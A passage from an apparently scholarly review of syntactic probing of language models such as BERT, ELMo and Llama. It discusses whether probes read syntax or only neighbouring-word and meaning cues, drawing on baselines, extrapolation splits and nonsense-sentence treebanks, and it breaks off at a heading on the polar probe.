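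Memorised words can account for only a small part of the success of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. When given word vectors without context, the probe did worse than the neighbour chain, which links each word to the next. But adding an untrained layer on top of those vectors more than doubled the probe's score, and such a layer can add to each word's vector only a random mixture of information about the other words in the sentence and their order.

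## Neighbouring words as an alternative explanation

Trained models also mix information about the surrounding words into each vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much information a single vector contains about the words around it. They argued that this information might be enough for a probe to score well even if the model has learned no syntax.

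A probe usually receives the vector of one word, or of the two words whose link it has to judge, so it cannot compare words across the sentence. A common argument for trusting probes is that if the probe still answers correctly, the model must have worked out the grammatical structure. This argument assumes that a word's vector does not also contain information about the neighbouring words.

### Naming the neighbours

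Kunz and Kuhlmann used a task from Zhang and Bowman in which a probe receives the vector of one word and must predict the word at a fixed offset from it. For example, given the vector of *was* in *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, the probe for offset −1 should predict *store* and the probe for offset −3 should predict *to*. They trained seven probes, for offsets from −3 to +3, on sentences from the English Web Treebank. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, was trained on 43,124 examples, and chose among 8,282 distinct words.

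The table gives the percentage of words that the probes named correctly. For BERT-base, each figure comes from the layer that did best at that offset.

| Vectors | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
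| BERT-base, best layer | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |

The first row shows how well a probe can guess the neighbours from the word alone (*States* often follows *United*, for example). The first column is a rough ceiling, which presumably stays below 100% because some test words never occur in the training examples. Compared with these two, 62.3% for the next word is high. Even three words away, BERT's vectors do more than twice as well as vectors without context.

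Kunz and Kuhlmann consider the figures conservative because a probe that predicts *walks* where the text has *walked* gets no credit, although *walks* would do almost as well for most grammatical purposes.

This finding is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of *Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2023) if BERT's vectors hold a good deal about nearby words in a form that BERT's own output layer cannot easily read. That study used no trained probe. It ran a sentence such as *Buddy chased the cat* through BERT and saved the vectors of one word, say *Buddy*, at every layer. It then ran the sentence again with all the other words blanked out, put the saved vectors back in place, and used BERT to predict the missing words. The right word was among BERT's top ten predictions only 22.1% of the time, and about 8% for two related models. But these figures cover all pairs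 of words in a sentence, however far apart, and BERT's training had not prepared it for sentences with nearly every word missing. A trained probe also gets thousands of examples from which to learn how the vectors store neighbouring words.

Newer models also contain information about neighbouring words, though not equally in all layers. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained similar probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which read from left to right. On ordinary text, the probes on Llama-2 gradually became worse at recovering the current and previous words from layer to layer, and better at recovering the next word. At the end of a name or a long word, their accuracy on the current and previous words dropped abruptly. For example, *Star* soon becomes hard to recover from the vector for *Wars* in *Star Wars*, perhaps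 because the model replaces the parts with the meaning of the whole. A left-to-right model can contain information about later words only by predicting them, and *Future Lens* (2023) found that a single vector in GPT-J contains information about more than one word ahead.

### The context-only hypothesis

From their results, Kunz and Kuhlmann formulated the *context-only hypothesis*, according to which the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They treat it as a null hypothesis that researchers must rule out before claiming to have found linguistic structure.

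A probe could identify the link between two words from their neighbours alone. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example *Atmosphere is always fun*. The treebank labels *Atmosphere* as the subject of *fun*, because its scheme treats *fun*, not *is*, as the main word. A probe for link types receives the vectors of both words and should answer "subject". Suppose that each vector holds only the word itself and an imprecise copy of its neighbours. The probe can then detect from the first vector that *is* follows *Atmosphere*, and from the second that *always* and, less reliably, *is* come before *fun*. From a few thousand labelled links, it can learn that a noun directly before *is* tends to be the subject of an adjective soon after *is*. It then gives the right answer, although neither vector marks *Atmosphere* as a subject.

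The same rule fails on *The colour of the walls is fun*. A probe using it would wrongly predict that *walls* depends on *fun*, because *walls* comes directly before *is*. The real subject is *colour*, which comes directly before *of*.

The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for a well-known pattern. Probes predict parts of speech best from BERT's lower layers and links between words best from its middle layers, an order that researchers have compared to the stages of a traditional language-processing program. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that the lower layers (2 and 3) are also the best for identifying a word's nearest neighbours, which matter most for tagging, and that the middle layers (5 and 6) are the best for identifying words further away, which matter more for links. Layer 6 was the best layer both in their own probes for links and for identifying words two steps away.

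### Baselines and smaller probes

Kunz and Kuhlmann sorted the usual baselines into four kinds and found that none of them excludes the context-only hypothesis.

Two of the three kinds of baseline, random vectors for each distinct word and control tasks with random labels, test only whether the probe can memorise. Neither involves the neighbouring words. The third is the model's own layer 0, which represents words without context. If a probe does better on layer 6 than on layer 0, it is using information from the context, but that information might be only the identities of the neighbouring words.

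The fourth kind, a network with random weights above the word vectors, is stronger because its vectors do contain information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained network may compress this information better, or preserve information about different neighbours. That is possible, but it fits poorly with Zhang and Bowman's LSTM results. Their probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network's vectors than from the trained network's, but predicted part-of-speech tags less accurately.

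Another common argument for the syntactic explanation is that the probe was too small, or had too few examples, to learn the task by itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that nobody has proved that any particular probe is too weak for a particular task. They searched learning theory for a lower bound on the number of examples needed and found only rules of thumb.

They also tested the argument on about 5,000 links from 400 sentences. One probe predicted the type of a link, and another predicted whether one word depends on another. They repeatedly halved the number of hidden units in the probes, from 64 down to one, and in separate runs the number of training examples, from 4,096 down to 64. If syntax is easy to read from layer 6, that layer's lead over layer 0 should grow as the probe gets weaker.

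The gap between the two layers shrank instead. Probes with very few hidden units scored almost the same on both layers. Layer 0 gave higher scores with up to 512 examples for predicting whether a link exists, and with up to 1,024 for predicting its type. After an informal look at the errors, Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that probes on layer 0 learn the simplest relations faster, such as the one between *the* and its noun. To spot that link, a probe mainly has to recognise *the*, which is easiest from a vector without context.

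Comparisons between probes trained on very little data partly measure how long the vectors are, as an experiment with ELMo by Kunz and Kuhlmann shows. ELMo's context-free vectors have half as many numbers as those of its first contextual layer, and probes on them scored lower throughout. Kunz and Kuhlmann then doubled the length of the context-free vectors by appending a copy of each vector to itself, which adds no information. Probes on the doubled vectors scored higher than probes on the contextual ones in runs with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the contextual layer was far ahead at 85.7%.

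These experiments are a good reason not to trust a single small probe, but they don't favour the context-only hypothesis over syntax. A probe trained on 64 examples has as little chance to learn where BERT encodes the neighbouring words as where it encodes the subject. A probe with one hidden unit has to encode every type of link in a single number, which would be hard whatever the vectors contained.

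A more direct test is to give a probe only a word and its neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann's four kinds of baseline do not include this test, but Tenney and colleagues had run it a year earlier. They took ELMo's context-free vectors and added a layer that combines each word's vector with those of the one or two words on either side. Across their tasks, one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the context-free vectors and the full ELMo, and two words closed 79%. For the types of dependency links, also taken from the English Web Treebank, the context-free vectors scored 80.4 and ELMo 93.9 on F1, which penalises both missed and false labels. They report that two words on each side captured 80–90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies. They probably mean 80–90% of the gap, since the context-free vectors alone reach 86% of ELMo's score.

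So most of what context adds on this task could come from a few nearby words. But Tenney and colleagues also split the scores by the distance between the linked words. ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, whereas the scores of the fixed-window probes dropped rapidly with distance. Two words on each side therefore cannot explain how ELMo's vectors help a probe label long links.

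### Whether the question has an answer

Besides criticising baselines, Kunz and Kuhlmann ask whether a vector encodes linguistic structure or only features that help with the probing task, and write that "this question cannot be satisfactorily answered." BERT's vectors are dense, which means that each property, such as being a subject, is spread over many numbers. They see a continuum between vectors with no useful information and vectors with a readable grammatical analysis, with no natural dividing line.

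If "neighbouring words" can mean every word in the sentence, they are right. The argument of Pimentel and colleagues implied that a strong enough probe could recover the sentence from the vectors and parse it from scratch. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) strengthened this point in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* by proving that transformer language models turn different texts into different sequences of vectors, both before and after training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that for GPT-2 there is always a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. These results concern the vectors of all positions together, while a probe receives one or two. Even so, they make it unlikely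 that measuring how much information the vectors contain will settle the question.

The hypothesis can be tested once it limits which neighbouring words the probe uses. For example, the claim that the probe uses only the two nearest words on each side is very probably false for long links in ELMo. Kunz and Kuhlmann's reply to the random-network baseline also weakens their case for the hypothesis. They suggest that the trained vectors might hold other features, which help with the task but have no deeper connection to it. If so, the probe uses more than the neighbours' identities, and the context-only hypothesis as they worded it is false. That would leave only the vaguer suspicion that these other features are not syntax.

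The word "identity" may also be too narrow. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, probed each word of sentences such as *The lawyer questioned the judge* for facts about the other words. They used past-tense verbs, whose form does not depend on the subject, so that only the noun itself showed whether the subject was singular or plural. Probes could still reliably tell which it was from BERT's vectors for the other words, even when extra words separated them from the subject. A probe that had to pick the subject out of 30 nouns did far better than chance but still made many errors. Klafka and Ettinger conclude that the vectors carry general features of the surrounding words more strongly than the words themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because picking one of 30 nouns is harder than choosing between singular and plural. If the conclusion is right, though, a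 probe could work from something like "a plural noun stands two words to the left", which is neither a memorised word nor a grammatical relation.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's pessimism is justified for average scores on ordinary text, where nearby words and grammar mostly lead to the same answer. It does not hold in general, because researchers can choose test items on which the two lead to different answers.

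### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

In an ordinary probing experiment, the training and test sentences are of the same kind, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) proposes *extrapolation splits*, which train the probe on easy items and test it on hard ones. If a shortcut stops working on the hard items, a probe that relies on it should fail, while one that has learned a real grammatical distinction should still succeed.

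To build such a split, they give each item $e$ a hardness score $m(e)$ and choose two thresholds:

$$D_{\text{easy}} = \{e \mid m(e) < m_1\}, \qquad D_{\text{hard}} = \{e \mid m(e) > m_2\}.$$

For most measures, $m_1$ is the median score and $m_2$ the score that three quarters of the items do not exceed. They applied this to part-of-speech tags and types of dependency links in the English Web Treebank, using a 64-unit probe on every layer of BERT-base. Each experiment has three arms:

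| Arm | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | all | all |
| Control | all | hard |
| Extrapolation | easy | hard |

The control arm is necessary because some items are hard even for a probe trained on similar ones. If a probe scores 90% in the standard arm and 60% in the extrapolation arm, the 30-point drop could come from its narrow training or from test items that are more difficult or ambiguous. A control score of 88% would suggest that the training is the cause, and a score of 62% would suggest the test items. Only the difference between the control and extrapolation scores measures the failure to generalise. The extrapolation arm also has fewer training items, which could lower its score, but accuracy fell by at most one point when Kunz and Kuhlmann removed half of the training items at random.

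Sentence length was a poor measure of hardness. One of their splits took its thresholds from readability research, counting sentences of fewer than 17 words as easy and those of more than 29 as hard. For tagging, the extrapolation arm was mostly one or two points below the control, and never more than three. This small gap is not strong evidence that the probe had learned something general, because long sentences consist largely of the same short stretches as short ones, so a shortcut based on neighbouring words works equally well in both.

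The length of the arc itself had a much bigger effect. An arc's length is the difference between the positions of its two words, so adjacent words have an arc of length 1. Half of the arcs in the data were no longer than 2, and three quarters were no longer than 4. The hard items were the arcs longer than 4, and the table shows the highest accuracy that any layer reached on them.

| Training arcs | Highest accuracy on long arcs (%) |
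|---|---|
| length 1 only | 46 |
| lengths 1 and 2 | 62 |
| all lengths (control) | 85 |

The control score shows that a probe can label most long links if its training includes them, so long links are not the main obstacle. A probe trained only on adjacent words gets fewer than half of them right. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that this test gives no evidence that the probe extracts linguistic knowledge from the vectors.

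They had similar success with a tagging measure that targets memorised words. An item is easy if the word has its most frequent tag. Otherwise it is hard, as when *barks* is a noun in a text where it is usually a verb. A probe that only looks up each word's usual tag would make no mistakes in this training set but would get almost every hard item wrong. Accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower in the control than in the standard arm, and 23 to 42 points lower in the extrapolation arm. It was very low in the first layers and clearly higher in the later ones, where the probe evidently relied less on the word alone.

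Measures that used probes to determine which items were hard worked badly. Under one measure, the hard items were those on which ten previously trained probes had made the largest errors. Tagging accuracy was very low in the extrapolation arm but generally about as low in the control, because the researchers had in effect collected items that probes get wrong anyway. Another measure counted items as easy if probes learned them quickly. The control then scored about as well as the standard arm, so the "hard" items were not really hard. Probes trained only on the easy items still did very badly, probably because those items left out whole patterns that the probes needed.

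### What a failed extrapolation means

An extrapolation score may be low because the language model does not represent a relation in the same way at different distances, or because the probe missed a general feature that is there.

Suppose that the vector of *dog* in *The dog barks* encodes both that the next word is a verb and that *dog* is the subject of its clause. In a training set of adjacent words, both predict the label "subject" equally well, so the probe will tend to use whichever is easier to read from the vector. If it relies on the first, it will fail on long links, even though the vectors contain the information it needed. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that an unlimited number of features can approximate the same labels, and that a negative result does not show that the knowledge is missing from the vectors.

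The arc-length split has another weakness that the control arm does not remove. Some types of link hardly ever join adjacent words. In *We left because it rained*, the link between *left* and *rained* has a length of 3, and links from a main verb to the verb of a *because*-clause are rarely shorter. A probe that trains only on adjacent words has few or no examples from which to learn the label for this relation, so it would fail here even if the vectors encoded the structure perfectly. The control probe does train on such links. Missing labels, rather than shortcuts, may therefore explain part of the gap between 46% and 85%, and part of the improvement to 62% with the milder split. Scoring only the types of link that are common at every length would separate the two effects.

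A success would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a probe trained only to label adjacent words could also label distant ones, nearby words would be unlikely to explain its success. Kunz and Kuhlmann defend their strict test by arguing that ordinary probing produces too many false positives, since probes can do well even on random vectors. That is a reasonable argument for using the test as a filter, but failing the test doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the structure.

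### Testing on unfamiliar topics

Later, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) made the test harder in *Dive into the Chasm* by training linear probes on some topics and testing them on others. They used 25,492 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, and compared the results with those of ordinary probes trained and tested on the same topics. Software supplied the grammatical labels. The table gives the change in F1 when the test topics were new, in points, averaged over the labels and across eight models.

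| Task | Change on new topics |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | −0.5 |
| Dependency links | −1.2 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | −4.5 |
| Whether an argument is for or against | −11.0 |

On average, scores on grammatical probes hardly fell, while scores on probes that depend on meaning fell much more. The drop varied between models, with the dependency score falling by 4.3 points for ALBERT but not falling for BERT. Dependency scores also fell for much larger models, from 38.3 to 35.4 for Pythia with 12 billion parameters and from 44.4 to 41.8 for Llama-2 with 13 billion. A version of Pythia whose training text contained no duplicates showed no loss (45.3 and 45.4).

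Unfamiliar words lowered probe scores more than unfamiliar topics did. Across five models, tagging scores on words absent from the probe's training data were 14 to 16 points below the overall score, whether or not the topic was new. For dependency links, the difference was only about 2 points. Waldis and colleagues suggest this is because an unfamiliar pair of words often contains a familiar one, such as *of*.

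They also removed information about how strongly each word belongs to a particular topic from the vectors. Tagging scores fell by up to 34.6 points for GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Among the contextual models, RoBERTa's performance dropped most, while BART's dependency score rose by 3.2 points.

The small loss on dependency links makes it unlikely that these probes depend heavily on the vocabulary of particular topics. It is much weaker evidence against the context-only hypothesis, because a new topic changes the nouns and verbs but keeps words like *the*, *of* and *is*, which are the neighbours that reveal most about grammar. For example, the rule that a noun directly before *is* is probably a subject works as well in texts about nuclear energy as in texts about gun control.

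## Syntactic probes tested on nonsense sentences

The meanings of nouns and verbs can also show how they relate. Anyone who sees the words *chopped*, *onion* and *chef*, in any order, will guess that the chef did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) use this example in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* to show that word order often adds little to what readers can infer from the words alone. A probe could likewise find the subject from vectors that roughly encode each word's meaning.

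Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often such guesses are right. They took verbs from ordinary text with their subjects and objects, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the words and asked people which noun was the doer. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%, where chance is 50%. A neural classifier given a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. The study left out pronouns and covered only these three words per clause, so it doesn't show how much of a whole syntax tree people could guess.

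Confusing the subject with the object hurts only probes that identify the type of a link. The structural probe does not identify link types, and *chef* and *onion* are both linked to *chopped*, whoever does the chopping. But meaning can help this probe decide which words attach to which. In *She ate the pasta with a fork*, *fork* depends on *ate*, because the fork is for eating. In *She ate the pasta with a sauce*, *sauce* depends on *pasta*. Both sentences have the same word classes in the same order, so the probe can distinguish their structures only by using the meaning of the last word.

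### Made-up words in real sentences

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that no probing study had rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax, because researchers usually scored their probes on meaningful text. They took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. For example, *The dogs chased a cat* might become *The plims drobed a skell*. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

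They took pseudowords from an existing database and inflected them with hand-written rules, producing 1,361 distinct forms. They then replaced each word in a sentence with a random pseudoword in the same grammatical form, such as a plural noun, or kept the original if they had no pseudoword in that form. Words like *the* and *of* stayed in place, and the sentence's syntax tree did not change. A probe that extracts only syntax should therefore do equally well on the original and nonsense sentences.

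Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of linear map as the structural probe, but it is trained only to produce the right minimum spanning tree, even if the distances themselves are wrong. The researchers scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and the perceptron probe by UUAS. The language models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

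Two of their baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on ordinary and nonsense sentences. The Path baseline is the neighbour chain that Hewitt and Manning also used. The Majority baseline gives every sentence of the same length the same tree. For twelve-word sentences, it counts how often each pair of positions, such as first and third, is linked in the twelve-word training sentences, then picks the tree whose links have the highest total count. There are too few examples to count beyond 40 words, so the baseline uses the chain for those sentences.

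All three models did worse on the nonsense sentences with both probes. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points, though BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline made of context-free fastText vectors with a marker for each word's position. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the Majority baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the Path baseline's 0.584.

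The percentages for the structural probe look large partly because the original leads were small. BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041, and GPT-2's gap of 0.004 is practically a tie. The 53% and the 20.4 points also come from different probes, scores and baselines, so BERT can still have a large lead on one and a small lead on the other without contradiction. Both probes evidently used information about the words themselves that was lost when pseudowords replaced them.

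### A guess that ignores the words

The Majority baseline does well enough to reveal another confound. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that some trees are much more common than others, and that a probe might use these frequencies to improve its guesses. By Cayley's formula, a sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-2}$ possible trees, ignoring the direction and type of the links, so a five-word sentence has $5^3 = 125$. If the probe also had to choose the top word of the tree and one of 36 types for each of the four links, there would be $5 \times 125 \times 36^4$ possibilities, just over a billion.

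The small number of possible trees is a problem mainly in short sentences. In a five-word sentence, four of the ten word pairs are linked, so a random tree gets 40% of the links right on average. In a twenty-word sentence, which has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible trees, a random tree gets 10% right on average. At that length, the confound depends on how much English sentences resemble each other.

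Pseudowords do not remove this resemblance. The Jabberwocky sentences have the same trees, word order and function words as the originals, and mostly the same word endings. A probe that has learned to link *the* to the next noun can still do so. Maudslay and Cotterell warn that even a near-perfect score on such sentences would not show that a model has a deep understanding of syntax.

### What else the pseudowords change

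Maudslay and Cotterell say the lower scores may reflect a weakness of the probes, so they draw no conclusion about what BERT has learned. Both probes learned their maps from the vectors of real words. If a language model places unfamiliar words in a different part of the vector space, the map may fail there even though the vectors still contain the syntax tree. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but Maudslay and Cotterell had too few pseudowords to do this.

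Language models split unfamiliar words into several pieces, each with its own vector. Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first piece's vector, which makes this worry more serious, because the ending that marks a pseudoword as a past-tense verb or a plural noun will often be in a later piece. In BERT and RoBERTa, attention can carry this information back to the first piece, but GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece cannot reflect the ending. This may be one reason GPT-2 did so badly.

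Some of the original trees are also impossible to recover from the nonsense sentences. In *She drobed the plim with a skell*, nobody can tell whether *skell* depends on *drobed* or on *plim*, but the treebank lists only the original sentence's attachment as correct. Real verbs carry grammatical information that pseudowords lack. English speakers know that *put* needs both an object and a place, which helps them attach *on the table* to the verb in *put the cup on the table*. So a lower score on pseudowords can result from lost grammatical information about words as well as from lost meaning.

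### Nonsense made of real words

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) avoided these problems in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* by replacing one third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with other real words from the same treebank. Each new word had the same part-of-speech tag as the old one, the same type of link to the word it depended on, and the same types of links to its own dependents. In one example, *Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V.* became *Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls*.

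They probed for constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, instead of links between single words. Their linear classifiers took as input the vectors of two neighbouring words. One classifier predicted the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words. Another predicted how deep this phrase lies in the tree compared with that of the previous pair, and a third predicted whether the first word forms a phrase by itself. Together, these predictions are enough to rebuild the whole phrase tree. The table gives F1 scores for labelled phrases. The random baseline has BERT's context-free word vectors but random weights in all its layers.

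| Training text | Test text | RoBERTa | BERT | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| one third replaced | one third replaced | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| two thirds replaced | two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |
| two thirds replaced | original | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |

RoBERTa's score falls by almost ten points when two thirds of the words change, but the random baseline falls too, so RoBERTa's lead shrinks only from 31.2 points to 28.1. The last row is perhaps the best evidence against an explanation based on meaning. A probe trained mostly on nonsense has little chance to learn which meanings go together, yet it scores 78.3 on real text, only about four points below a probe trained on real text.

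Arps and colleagues included nonsense in the training data, as Maudslay and Cotterell had recommended. Their results do not quite refute Maudslay and Cotterell, because none of these combinations trains a probe on ordinary text and tests it on nonsense. The results suggest that a probe can work without most word meanings, but a probe trained on ordinary text may still use them.

The altered sentences that Arps and colleagues used were also often ungrammatical, because the procedure replaced function words and did not check agreement. One contains *did rejected*. They acknowledge that such errors may account for part of the drop.

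### Grammatical nonsense in five languages

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the errors. They created nonsense versions of treebanks in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, called SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies). They replaced only content words and again required each new word to occur elsewhere with the same kinds of links, so a verb with an object could be replaced only by another verb that takes one. They also added language-specific rules, such as changing *an* to *a* when *bicycle* replaces *apple*.

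Annotators judged whether SPUD sentences were grammatical, and did the same for sentences from an older method by Gulordava and colleagues, which matches only word class and inflection. They accepted 87% of the SPUD sentences in French, 78% in English and 73% in German, compared with 0%, 36% and 10% for the older method. The samples were small, with only 30 French sentences, but SPUD is clearly better. Still, annotators did not accept more than a quarter of the German SPUD sentences, although the method was meant to keep sentences grammatical.

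The probe, DepProbe, learned from ordinary text, as in Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment. It combines a distance map like the structural probe's with a classifier for the type of each link, so it can produce directed, labeled trees. The table shows the percentage of words whose head (the word they depend on) DepProbe identified correctly. The scores on nonsense sentences are the original scores minus the reported drops. mBERT is a BERT trained on many languages, and the baseline uses only mBERT's context-free word vectors.

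| Language | mBERT, original | mBERT, nonsense | Baseline, original | Baseline, nonsense | mBERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 19.8 → 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 28.6 → 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 27.8 → 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 34.7 → 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 28.8 → 28.9 |

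mBERT loses three to seven points, but the baseline loses about as much, so the lead hardly changes and even grows in German. Whatever context adds to the vectors, the probe can apparently use nearly all of it in nonsense sentences. The losses were larger for mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. They ranged from 5.4 points in Russian to 12.6 in Arabic. Arps and colleagues attribute this to its one-sided context.

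They also made a cruder version of the English nonsense, in which the new words had to match the originals in word class but not in their syntactic links. mBERT's drop then grew from 3.8 to 8.2 points. Maudslay and Cotterell's pseudowords lowered their models' scores by 15.4 points on sentences from the same treebank. The comparison is rough, because the probes, models and scores differ and the cruder methods probably change more of the words. Still, it suggests that much of the drop with pseudowords came from their strangeness and the loss of grammatical information, and less from the loss of meaning.

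However, SPUD removes less meaning than its name suggests. It replaced only 38% of all words in the English test set, because it leaves function words unchanged and some content words have no suitable substitute. It replaced 59% of the verbs. In clauses where the verb was not replaced, the probe could still use the original verb's meaning, though the nouns around it had usually been changed.

### Swapping the subject and the object

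In all these treebanks, meaning is useless as a cue. The test is harder when meaning suggests the wrong answer, as in *The onion chopped the chef*. Papadimitriou and colleagues built such sentences by swapping the subject and object in treebank sentences. They had trained their probe, a small network with 64 hidden units, to tell subjects from objects using 864 examples of each from ordinary text.

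In the higher layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probe usually classified the same noun as an object in the original sentence and as a subject in the swapped one. Both sentences contain the same words, so the meanings of the individual words cannot explain the difference, and the models must represent something about word order.

They also looked at ordinary sentences in which a noun has an untypical role. The probe did badly on these nouns in the early layers and improved only later, while its average over all sentences was high from the start because typical nouns are so common. The poor early results are partly due to how they defined untypical nouns. A noun counted as untypical if a probe on its context-free vector got its role wrong, so that probe scored zero on untypical nouns by definition. The improvement in later layers is still informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

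When the researchers moved words up to two places and retrained the probe on the scrambled sentences, its accuracy on untypical nouns fell almost to chance. The probe therefore needs more than a noun's rough position in the sentence. But the subject of a simple English clause usually comes just before its verb, in both ordinary and swapped sentences, so a vector that records only that a verb follows soon would be enough for most of them. The swap rules out meaning as the explanation for the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be relying on neighbouring words.

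Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also tried to separate meaning from grammar, using newer models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they trained a linear probe on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to tell ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The probe outperformed the models' own sentence probabilities on standard tests of English grammar, but did worse than them when both sentences in a pair were grammatical and only one was plausible. A probe that relied mainly on meaning should have shown the opposite pattern. However, the probe only classifies whole sentences, so its success does not show that the vectors contain a syntax tree.

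Researchers who probe for syntax trees still often use only meaningful text. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which applied the structural probe to successive layers of BERT, lists semantic cues among its limitations and suggests Jabberwocky sentences as a remedy.

### Whether people would pass the test

A drop in performance on nonsense sentences counts against a model only if people who know the language would not show a similar drop. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested people and BERT on such sentences. They asked people to choose the more correct sentence from pairs such as *The admissions sing* and *The admissions sings*, and kept the answers of 270 participants. For BERT, they blanked out the verb and compared the probabilities of its two forms. The sentences had nine different structures, four of which had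 an attractor between the subject and the verb.

People were less accurate on meaningless sentences than on meaningful ones in every structure except the simplest, and the drop in accuracy tended to be largest where there was an attractor. BERT showed a similar pattern, but its drops were mostly larger. Some sensitivity to meaning is therefore normal even in a task that should require only grammar, though BERT is more sensitive than people. This experiment tested BERT's predictions rather than a probe, and the size of the human effect does not show how far a UUAS score should fall.

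*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) objects to the standard that a model should process syntax independently of particular words. The paper takes the constructionist view that speakers learn a vast network of constructions instead of a few abstract rules. A construction pairs a form with a function and often restricts the words that fit into it. For example, *ago* normally follows a period of time, so a listener interprets *three rest stops ago* as a time. On this view, grammar depends on the frequency, similarity and meaning of particular words. A model that ignored these would be less like a human speaker, and a benchmark that scored it higher for ignoring them would measure the wrong thing.

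They cite evidence that non-linguists rely more than linguists on the particular words when judging sentences with long-distance dependencies. They also criticise Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme behind Maudslay and Cotterell's test and SPUD, because it assumes that all languages share one set of relations and treats idioms and other unusual patterns inconsistently. Its labels depend partly on meaning, so a nonsense treebank keeps annotations that were based on meaning its sentences no longer have, as with the fork and the sauce.

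This is a good reason not to expect identical scores on sense and nonsense. It is a weaker objection to Maudslay and Cotterell's main argument, that a score on ordinary text cannot support a claim about syntax as something separate from meaning. A constructionist rejects that separation and so would have no reason to make the claim. People can also understand that the onion did the chopping, absurd as it is, so a model that always chose the most likely meaning would fail by constructionist standards too.

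The same disagreement affects how people interpret newer results on ordinary text. Vigneaux and colleagues scored the structural probe separately on 42 types of link and measured how varied the head words of each type are, counting words with similar meanings as nearly the same. After they adjusted for the distance between the linked words, each additional bit of variety was associated with a score about 8 points lower for BERT-base, and they found the same tendency in four other models. They interpret this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. A constructionist would expect a similar pattern in any system that learns grammar from particular words. We can't tell from the correlation which interpretation is right, partly because types of link with varied heads may also be harder for other reasons, such as joining whole clauses.

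## Structural probes on controlled English sentences

Nonsense sentences keep the word order of real text, so a probe can still score well on them by linking nearby words. To expose this shortcut, researchers need sentences in which they control the distance between related words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) generated about 80,000 such sentences for *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on 11,827 ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, then tested whether the probes could link verbs to their subjects in the generated sentences. They took the vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large (340 million parameters) and of two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters each).

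### The polar probe

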